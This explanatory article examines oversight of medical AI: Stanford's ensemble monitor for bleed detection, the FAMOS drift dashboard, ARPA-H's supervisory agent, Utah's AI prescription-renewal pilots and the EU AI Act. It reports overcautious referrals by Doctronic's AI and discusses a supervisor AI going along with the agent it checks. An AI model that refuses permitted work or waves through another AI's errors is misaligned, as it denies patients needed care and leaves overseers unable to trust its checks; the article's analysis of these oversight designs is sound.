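Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 past scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. They applied it to two AI systems, one of them an FDA-cleared commercial product. According to the study's case counts, the commercial product was wrong on 592 scans. It missed 532 bleeds (40%) and reported 60 that weren't there.

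The product was right on 91% of the scans where all five models agreed with it, and on 65% of the others. The models tended to agree fully with the product on large bleeds and clearly normal brains, but disagreed with one another on small bleeds and look-alikes such as tumours.

But on 138 scans the AI was wrong and all five models agreed with it. These scans account for 23% of the AI's errors, though the researchers describe them as a small percentage of cases, which is true of all the scans. Of the 138, 117 were missed bleeds, so 22% of the bleeds the AI missed came with a message of increased confidence. The study's accuracy figures imply that only about 19% of the missed bleeds triggered a warning, and the rest got "similar confidence".

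Shared errors like these are the main weakness of the design. If each of the five models missed 40% of bleeds, as the product did, and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss a given bleed only about 1% of the time (0.4^5). But although the models had different designs, they learned from the same scans, and a very faint bleed is hard for any of them to detect. The commercial product may have learned from the same public dataset too, but the researchers couldn't find out because its vendor doesn't disclose the training data.

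The monitor measures disagreement about the answer, so it also doesn't check whether the scan was of good quality or reached the AI in the right form. Fang and colleagues found that it performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, probably because the training data represented some groups poorly.

### Why the value depends on how common bleeding is

At Stanford, about 35% of head scans of inpatients showed a bleed, compared with 9% for outpatients and 7% in the emergency department. The researchers therefore recalculated their results for scans with bleeding rates of 30%, 15% and 5%. Converted into approximate numbers per 10,000 scans, their percentages look like this:

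| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" results: errors flagged | "Bleed" results: false alarms | "No bleed" results: errors flagged | "No bleed" results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 90 | 230 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 115 | 15 | 40 | 140 |

When bleeding is rare, many of the AI's "bleed" results are wrong, so a warning about one is usually justified. If 5% of cases have a bleed, 46% of "bleed" results are correct, and correcting the flagged errors would raise this to about 63%. But nearly all "no bleed" results are right, so most warnings about them are false.

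Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "bleed" results are worth having at all three rates, but that warnings about "no bleed" results are clearly worth having only at 30%. They base this on comparing the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of false alarms, which treats an extra look and a missed bleed as equally bad. At the 5% rate, a radiologist who spent two extra minutes on each of the 180 warnings about "no bleed" results would need six hours, and 40 of those patients would have a bleed. Many emergency departments would accept six hours of extra checking for the chance to catch 40 missed bleeds. More than one in five of these warnings would be right, compared with 5% of Michigan's early sepsis alerts.

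The real benefit would be smaller, though. The researchers assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error, but no radiologist used the monitor in the study. Radiologists read every scan anyway and would have found some of those 40 bleeds unaided. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that some radiologists would stick with the AI's answer even after a warning.

"Increased confidence" messages are harder to justify than warnings. They are meant to save effort, and more than half of the scans in the study received one. But if 5% of scans contain a bleed, about 45 bleeds missed by the AI in every 10,000 scans would carry an "increased confidence" message, slightly more than the 40 that would carry a warning. A radiologist who looked less carefully at scans with these messages could cancel out the benefit of the warnings. A cautious hospital could display only the warnings,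 at least until it had tested how its radiologists respond to the "increased confidence" messages.

### FAMOS and gradual decline

Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over weeks, since a change might mean the AI was getting worse. A British company, Newton's Tree, built its Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) for this purpose. FAMOS monitors AI tools from several vendors on one dashboard, and the company tried it with chest X-ray software from Qure.ai and Annalise at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The trial was part of the AI Airlock, a programme the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses to test ways of regulating medical AI.

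FAMOS tracks changes in the quality of the images going into the AI, the pattern of results coming out, and the agreement rate, which is the share of AI decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. A change in image quality might come from a new scanner, and a change in the results might come from a failing model or an outbreak of pneumonia. A rising agreement rate might mean that clinicians have stopped checking the AI's decisions.

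On the third measure, agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. Each site had four people reading X-rays, with a similar mix of normal and abnormal cases. Leeds used three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, working from nine to five. Glasgow used four trainees, who sometimes worked at night or in the early morning.

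The MHRA says the rise may suggest automation bias. Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, an article by the company's chief executive, Haris Shuaib, states without qualification that one site showed more of it. The interim data can't show whether automation bias caused the rise. The Glasgow trainees might have been tired, or they might have been getting better at reading X-rays and so agreeing with correct results more often. One reader could also have produced the whole trend. The simplest check would be whether the readers also agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong.

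### A warning about one patient and a warning about a trend

The Stanford monitor and FAMOS both work in "real time", but in different senses. The Stanford monitor's warning is useful as soon as it appears. According to Shuaib, FAMOS displays its figures within 20 seconds of the AI's output. But no one can tell from one more X-ray whether there is a trend.

| | Stanford's monitor | FAMOS |
|---|---|---|
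| What prompts a warning | Disagreement about one scan | A shift over many scans |
| Who sees it | The radiologist reading the scan | The hospital and the AI's manufacturer; regulators can see combined trends |
| What they may do | Ignore the AI's result, look again or ask a colleague | Investigate, retrain staff, change working patterns or repair the AI |
| What it can't show | An error that all the models share | Whether any particular result was wrong |

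In March 2025, MHRA held a workshop on how to use such a dashboard. One suggestion in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) was to investigate any measure that moved by 5%. This rule would cause more false alarms when there are fewer scans. If the true agreement rate is a steady 90%, a weekly figure based on 50 X-rays will be at least five percentage points off by chance in almost a quarter of weeks. With 200 X-rays, this happens in about 2% of weeks.

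Another suggestion was to set two thresholds, a low one that prompts closer monitoring and a high one that requires action. This is a sensible way to respond early without constantly adjusting the AI, which some participants warned can make a model drift. But neither threshold would reveal a decline that affected only one group of patients, because FAMOS doesn't include demographic data.

It is also unclear who has to act. Shuaib describes confusion over whether vendors, clinicians or IT teams are responsible for monitoring. At the workshop, manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other didn't engage. Participants thought the hospital's managers could handle a change in how staff use the AI, while the manufacturer is ultimately responsible for monitoring the product. A hospital should name a person responsible for each measure before it turns the dashboard on, because three organisations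 looking at the same graph may each expect another to act.

### An AI supervisor for heart patients

A radiologist using the Stanford monitor still reads every scan. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) wants to give AI much more independence. Its ADVOCATE programme is paying companies to build an AI agent that looks after people with heart failure between appointments, answering their questions and changing some of their prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. A second AI, the supervisory agent, will monitor the first.

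ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires the supervisor to assess what the patient writes and what the clinical agent proposes, including the risk of doing nothing, and to decide whether the action can go ahead or needs a clinician's review. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must trigger a "hard-stop analysis" and switch the agent to a safe mode. The supervisor must also keep a log for auditors and regulators and work for diseases other than heart failure.

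For example, if a patient mentioned feeling faint and an hour later the clinical agent proposed raising his dose of a blood pressure drug, the supervisor should hold the change and send it to a clinician. Therapy coaches like Grow Therapy's already use a second language model to check for danger, but ADVOCATE's supervisor would judge medical decisions.

ARPA-H has chosen a Stanford team to build it. The team plans three stages, each needing more computing power than the last. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies fixed rules, and the third uses an AI agent to research the clinical agent's claims and, for each verdict, write a rationale that a person can inspect.

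Health systems must require clinician approval in high-risk situations, clinicians handle the cases that the supervisor sends them, and their corrections help train both agents. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. But the programme's stated aim is to move beyond having clinicians approve each output, and ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells developers that "more automation is preferred". The targets require the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year but set no time limit for the clinician, even though a patient's treatment may be on hold until the clinician responds.

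### Whether one AI should check another

The best argument for an AI supervisor is that people can't review everything and often review badly. The MHRA calls human-in-the-loop review "an ineffective mitigation strategy" because of automation bias. That is too strong, since the doctors in Biro's study still fixed a third of the faulty drafts.

ADVOCATE's targets show how much work a supervisor could save. By the end of the second year, the clinical agent must make serious errors less than 3% of the time, and the supervisor must judge its accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. Suppose the agent produces 10,000 outputs with 300 serious errors, and the supervisor catches 95% of the errors and clears 95% of the other outputs. The supervisor would send clinicians 285 real errors and 485 false alarms. At two minutes each, checking these 770 outputs would take about 26 hours, compared with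 333 hours for all 10,000. More than a third of the alerts would be real, which should help clinicians take them seriously.

Only 15 serious errors would get past the supervisor. But if it shared the clinical agent's blind spots as much as Stanford's bleeding models shared each other's, it would miss 23% of the errors, or 69. ARPA-H recognises this danger and requires developers to build the two agents independently, partly to prevent "AI sycophancy", in which one AI goes along with the other. Separate teams may not be enough. ARPA-H won't fund new foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build such agents, so both agents will be built on existing ones, possibly the same one. They will also be trained on records from the same health systems. If those records reflect a common mistake in treating heart failure, both agents may fail to detect it.

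A shared error does more harm in ADVOCATE than in radiology. If the Stanford monitor fails to flag a bleed the AI missed, the radiologist may still see it. But if ADVOCATE's supervisor approves a wrong dose, the patient may take it before any clinician knows. An AI monitor that adds warnings to a human's reading therefore needs much less supporting evidence than one that replaces the reading.

ADVOCATE could collect that evidence when the health system Kaiser Permanente runs the agents silently, which it plans to do first. Clinicians could read a random 3,000 of the outputs that the supervisor had passed, without knowing its verdict. In the example above, they would find about five serious errors if the supervisor met its target, and about 22 if it shared the clinical agent's blind spots. Reading the outputs at two minutes each would take 100 hours, a small expense for a programme with a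 budget of $62.7 million.

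## Utah's prescription pilots, where physician review is withdrawn in stages

ADVOCATE's developers are still building their agents, but since January 2026 Utah residents have been able to ask an AI chatbot from Doctronic, a US company, to renew their prescriptions. At first, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, physicians will later review renewals after they have gone out, and eventually they will review only a sample.

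Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company for up to a year at a time if the agency that regulates the field, here the Division of Professional Licensing, agrees. Federal medical device law still applies, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

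### From the chatbot to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman is about to run out of blood pressure tablets and can't see her doctor for five weeks. She proves her identity online, uploads a photograph of the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. Doctronic checks a national database to see whether a doctor has since changed her prescription. If the AI judges the renewal appropriate, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It isn't allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The fee is $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

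The escalation rules are in Utah's contract with Doctronic, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The AI must refer a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the medicine may be causing complications. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Every renewal reaches the pharmacist labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

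The pharmacist's power becomes more important as the physicians withdraw, because once nobody approves each renewal in advance, the pharmacist is the last person who can question it before the patient has the medicine. But the pharmacist presumably sees the order and not the interview, so a renewal based on a badly conducted interview could look normal. A pharmacist who escalates a concern reaches a physician who works for the company whose AI made the decision. A pharmacist with serious doubts might do better to phone the patient's own doctor, whose details the state says Doctronic can supply on request.

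### Before release, afterwards, then a sample

The contract sets out three phases. In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after it has taken effect. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

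In the terms used for other programmes, phase one keeps a human in the loop and the later phases rely on retrospective review. The contract sets no deadline for the phase two reviews, though the state has promised that they will happen "soon after" the prescription goes out. That is adequate for most of these medicines, since a physician who finds a mistake the next morning can phone the patient before it does much harm. It is less adequate for a blood thinner that interacts with something the patient started taking last week. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the one in the contract.

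Under monthly sampling, reviewers will never see most mistakes. If the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and 10 are dangerous, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous renewal, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. If the reviewer recognises only one dangerous renewal in three, about the rate at which doctors in Biro's study caught faulty drafts, the chance of finding any falls to 15% with the 5% sample and 29% with the 10% sample.

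A physician's name will still appear on every renewal, including those no physician reads. The contract protects these physicians from some disciplinary action if they only serve as the named prescriber. That seems fair, since they would otherwise be answerable for decisions they had no chance to check. But a patient who sees a doctor's name on the label could easily assume that a doctor had looked at the request.

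### What the number 250 counts

Accounts of the pilot disagree about when phase one ends. The signed contract defines the end by the number of patients, but one patient may renew several medicines. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third. So 250 patients could easily mean 500 prescriptions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the original rule as 250 filled prescriptions in total, which differs from the contract. It also says the office has since replaced this rule. Medicines now advance in groups, and a group becomes eligible for phase two once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within it, though the office must still approve each move.

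The new rule is a large improvement. The contract sorts the medicines into at least nine classes, including heart drugs, mental health drugs and drugs that prevent clots. If the groups follow these classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, 250 for each class. Under a single total of 250, nearly all of those prescriptions might have been for common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs, and the AI could have begun renewing blood thinners by itself after physicians had checked only a few blood thinner prescriptions.

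Drugs in the same group can still carry very different risks. The "metabolic" class includes metformin, a common diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The state has also removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them. Both were on the list it approved before launch.

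### The first five months

At the launch, a state spokesperson said that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The figure probably comes from Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug, and agreement in the pilot was lower.

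The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining cases the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Converted into 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

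| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| First physician wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Neither physician approves | 22 |
| AI refers the case and the physician agrees it should have | 193 |
| AI refers the case and the physician finds this overcautious | 87 |

The first two rows add up to the 97% agreement that Doctronic has quoted publicly. This figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

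A fairer figure would also count renewals that the first physician approved but the second would have queried. The published data don't include these cases, but they allow a rough estimate. In about 6% of recommended renewals, the first physician had doubts and the second did not. If the two were equally strict and reviewed in random order, the reverse should occur in about another 6%. Both physicians would then approve only about 85% of recommended renewals.

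On the same assumption, two physicians would agree with each other about 88% of the time, including the 3% of cases that both would query. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, similarly claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also means that physicians reading the same interview often reach different conclusions, so agreement with one of them is a rather loose standard.

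The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the AI's recommendations rather than deciding each renewal independently. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some of them approved renewals they would have questioned if they had seen only the interview. The state could measure this by hiding the recommendation from a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two halves' approval rates.

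### Tuning the AI to refer fewer patients

Reviewers considered 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The office called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

The office is right to be patient, because an unnecessary referral takes up a few minutes of a physician's time, while an unsafe renewal could put someone in hospital. Tuning would also change the system that the physicians have been checking, so the earlier record would be weaker evidence about the version in use, as with the new model halfway through the AMIE study. A simple precaution would be to restart the count of 250 after any change that makes the AI more likely to approve.

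The contract could discourage the company from escalating requests. One of its benchmarks for phase one is the share of requests that the AI approves. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but a company that charges for renewals and reports its approval rate as a measure of performance has at least some reason to do so.

### 2,317 requests and 13 safety concerns

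On October 22, 2026, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public radio station KUER published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

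These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of 2,317 requests, it would have recommended about 1,670 renewals. Perhaps the 72% covers only people who finished the interview, and many others failed the identity check, asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list or gave up partway through. The reason matters for safety because someone who gives up and then goes without blood pressure tablets has also been harmed, and an agreement rate doesn't count such cases.

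If physicians reviewed all of the completed renewals, which numbered fewer than 600, the 13 were at least 2.2% of them. The physicians presumably stopped those 13 in phase one, which is a good argument for having physicians review renewals. The founders told Fortune (2026) in January that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. If it made 20,000 renewals a year under phase three, then at the same rate about 430 would be ones that two physicians would reject. A sample of 5% to 10% would include between 22 and 43 of those, and the pharmacy would fill most of the others without anyone having questioned them.

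The low volume has at least kept physician review in place. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so no more than two groups of medicines could have reached 250. The original agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state renewed it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients in November, which suggests that the state renewed the agreement.

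### Legion's 98% and 99%

Doctronic's contract requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with its AI but doesn't set a minimum. A later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, is stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review Legion's first 250 requests before release and agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 after release and must agree more than 99% of the time before monthly sampling begins.

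Legion's AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It must pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy. These are stop criteria for a single session, much more specific than Doctronic's "clinical complexity".

Doctronic would have failed Legion's first test, which requires more than 98% agreement across 250 cases and so allows at most four disagreements. A 91% agreement rate would produce about 22, and even the 97% figure would produce seven or eight. The comparison is a little unfair, since Doctronic covers many more kinds of medicine and its reviewers mostly asked for more information instead of refusing. But if 98% is the right standard for antidepressants, it is hard to see why blood thinners should have no numerical standard.

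Passing the first test would not prove much, however. A company with four disagreements in 250 has an observed rate of 1.6%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 4%. The second test allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000. The table shows how often a system would pass each of Legion's tests, assuming that requests are independent and the physicians' standards stay the same.

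| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the 250 test | Chance of passing the 1,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |
| 4% | 3% | Almost none |

The second test distinguishes good systems from mediocre ones much better than the first, but during it prescriptions reach patients before a physician sees them. A system with a 2% disagreement rate has a 44% chance of passing the first test. It would then send out about 20 questionable renewals before failing the second.

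The state could reduce this risk by requiring the larger test before release, which would take more of physicians' time. Alternatively, it could return to prior approval as soon as the tenth disagreement makes a pass impossible, which at a 2% disagreement rate would happen after about 500 requests on average. The department's summary doesn't mention stopping early.

### Why agreement measures neither harm nor benefit

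An agreement rate doesn't measure what happened to the patient. For example, a man who takes levothyroxine might not have had a blood test for two years. If the AI renewed his prescription because he said he felt well, and the physician agreed, the pilot would count a success even if his dose was now too high and he later developed an irregular heartbeat. If the physician had asked for a blood test and the result had been normal, the pilot would have counted a disagreement, although the renewal was safe.

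The physician and the AI can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same interview. Nonalgorithmic cites a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine that found nothing in the public materials to show that Doctronic can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The critique states, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If the patient forgets to mention kidney disease, both the AI and the reviewer may miss it.

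The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this problem by weighing the advantages of access to patients' health records against how doctors ordinarily renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, and a careful interview could improve on that. But an ordinary practice usually has the patient's chart, even if the clinician doesn't check it. The state's slides for the licensing board later listed better health record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

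The state does receive some information about harm. After about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page of updates on the pilot, reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk in each case where its physicians disagreed with the AI, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more useful than a count of disagreements, but it would be better if someone outside the company made them. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

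The absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the contract requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes from a renewal only if it becomes aware of them. A patient who collapses two months later will probably go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. To find such cases, Doctronic could phone every patient when their supply is due to run out and ask about side effects, new diagnoses and hospital visits.

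Even with perfect reporting, the pilot is too small to detect many harms. Suppose that one patient in 200 normally suffers a serious problem with a medicine within 90 days, and that AI renewal doubles this to one in 100. Researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The contract allows sampling to begin after 1,250. This is probably why regulators use agreement instead, which they can measure with a few hundred cases. That choice is defensible for an early test as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of safety.

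There is even less evidence of benefit. The office says in its update that it "does not yet have robust evidence on benefits", because most outcome measures belong to later phases. It has heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access, service in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. If he is right, the potential benefit is large, but these figures don't measure Doctronic's effect on the problem. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that the researchers also think AI renewal may help in carefully defined settings, particularly if more people keep taking their medicines.

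Measuring benefits later makes some sense, since waiting for a physician removes part of the speed that is supposed to help patients. But it means the state could reduce the physicians' role, and so accept more risk, before it knows what patients gain. The state could start now by using pharmacy records to compare how many days Doctronic's patients and similar people who renew through their doctors go without a medicine between supplies.

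### The licensing board's call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physicians' licences, is made up mostly of doctors. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the board's members learned of the pilot from the news, according to their chair. The failure to tell them earlier was odd, because the contract included a promise to share the pilot's performance results with the state medical board.

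On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses, side effects and other medicines change. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also objected that nobody had consulted the board.

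The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every refill. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their changes. The officials reminded the board that its role was advisory and criticised its members for preparing the letter outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

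This reply is a fairly strong defence of phase one. A physician who reads an interview may well do more than a busy practice does for a routine refill, though only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. The reply is much less convincing about phases two and three. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) complained to the state in May that such designs make human review "episodic" rather than continuous. The dispute might have been easier to settle if the two sides had treated suspending the pilot and reducing review as separate questions. The state could have continued phase one while giving the board a vote on whether to move beyond it.

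Under the contract, Utah's AI office can end the pilot agreement at any time and for any reason. But the contract sets no threshold, such as a number of serious harms or unsafe renewals, at which the office must stop the pilot. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses only if the plan is inadequate. Perrone reported in July that the pilot's overseers were five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. They could recognise a software fault quickly, but would need clinical advice to judge whether a disagreement about a heart drug was serious.

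Relations have since improved. The licensing board set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals and safeguards. The state also has an advisory group on AI in health care, whose members include Mark Sendak, who helped build Sepsis Watch at Duke, and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who has criticised the pilot. These arrangements give doctors more influence, but the licensing board still can't suspend a pilot itself.

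### Outside evaluators

Mello discussed the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026). *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarises her concerns, which included the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation after launch. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. By October, however, ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, were checking Doctronic's figures, according to Nonalgorithmic's account of the KUER report.

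Volunteers may be good reviewers, and it helps that they don't work for Doctronic, but their main limitation is time. If each of 600 completed renewals took ten minutes to check, ten people would need ten hours each, which is manageable. But about 40 new proposals are also awaiting evaluation, according to the state's slides. The office now plans to have approved outside evaluators examine new proposals, and it describes auditing firms and academic health organisations checking decision logs and testing safeguards.

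Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised the state's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). TechTarget reports that he favours a licensing system for AI, like the one for doctors, with common standards of readiness. The state's slides include a similar long-term option, in which an AI would undergo a federal evaluation and then a "digital residency" under state supervision. Common standards would at least prevent one company from needing 98% agreement while another has no required figure.

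### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah announced a new round of pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI joined Doctronic and Legion in renewing prescriptions. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, also signed on to the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

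The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than the others because the AI diagnoses the patient and recommends a new treatment. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, though doctors must still review every case. The AI may choose only from low-risk creams and gels, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

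| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines | Diagnose and treat milder acne |
| Review before release | One physician, for 250 prescriptions per group | One physician, for 250 requests | Two physicians, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the contract | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
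| Review afterwards | Every decision for 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, above 99% | Weekly |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, but a mistaken prescription for acne cream is usually much easier to correct than one for an antidepressant. The requirement for two independent physicians is also better than Doctronic's arrangement, in which a second physician reviews only when the first has doubts.

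"No missed hard stops" is a stricter condition when more patients should trigger one. If 300 people use the service and only 30 should be blocked, the AI could block all 30 and still have an underlying miss rate of up to about 10%, by the rule of three. Outside evaluators could test the AI without putting anyone at risk by inventing 300 patients who are pregnant, under age or severely affected. If the AI blocked all 300, the upper limit would fall to 1%.

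The most useful addition is a rule for restoring full physician review. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. Any such event immediately pauses the AI's power to act without prior approval, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's contract has no such rule, and the state could add one before it lets the first group of medicines into phase two.

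## What the law requires of the human overseer

Utah writes the duties of reviewing physicians into a separate agreement with each company. The European Union sets general duties in one law, the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI medical device is automatically high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. This category includes most software that reads scans or suggests diagnoses. But hospitals don't yet have to follow the rules on human oversight, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

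### What the maker builds and whom the hospital assigns

Article 14 of the Act sets out what the maker must do. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
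- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The maker has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not require a person to approve every output of a medical system. Either a physician who approves each result or a nurse who watches a dashboard could satisfy it.

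The item on automation bias is the weakest. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had AI training and still did much worse when the model's advice was wrong. A hospital can easily document that its staff are aware of automation bias, but the number of planted errors they catch would be much better evidence that they can oversee the system.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This matches the four conditions for meaningful oversight fairly well, except that it doesn't mention time. "Support" could include time, but a hospital might also argue that it had complied even if it gave a well-trained doctor far more alerts than anyone could check.

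The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". This stop criterion sets no numerical threshold, and a committee that meets monthly, like Michigan's, would struggle to apply it. The hospital also needs a fallback for patients who were relying on the system.

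Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of surveyed hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

Many health chatbots may fall outside these duties. Dennstädt and colleagues put chatbots that give general health information, and symptom checkers on hospital websites, in a lower class whose main requirement is telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and no one has to watch the conversations. The maker's stated purpose affects which class applies. A chatbot that offers a patient possible diagnoses, as AMIE does, would be hard to keep out of the medical device rules, and therefore out of the high-risk class. A chatbot like Tessa might stay out if its maker presented it as a source of wellness information.

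### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Guides written before July, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give the old date of August 2026.

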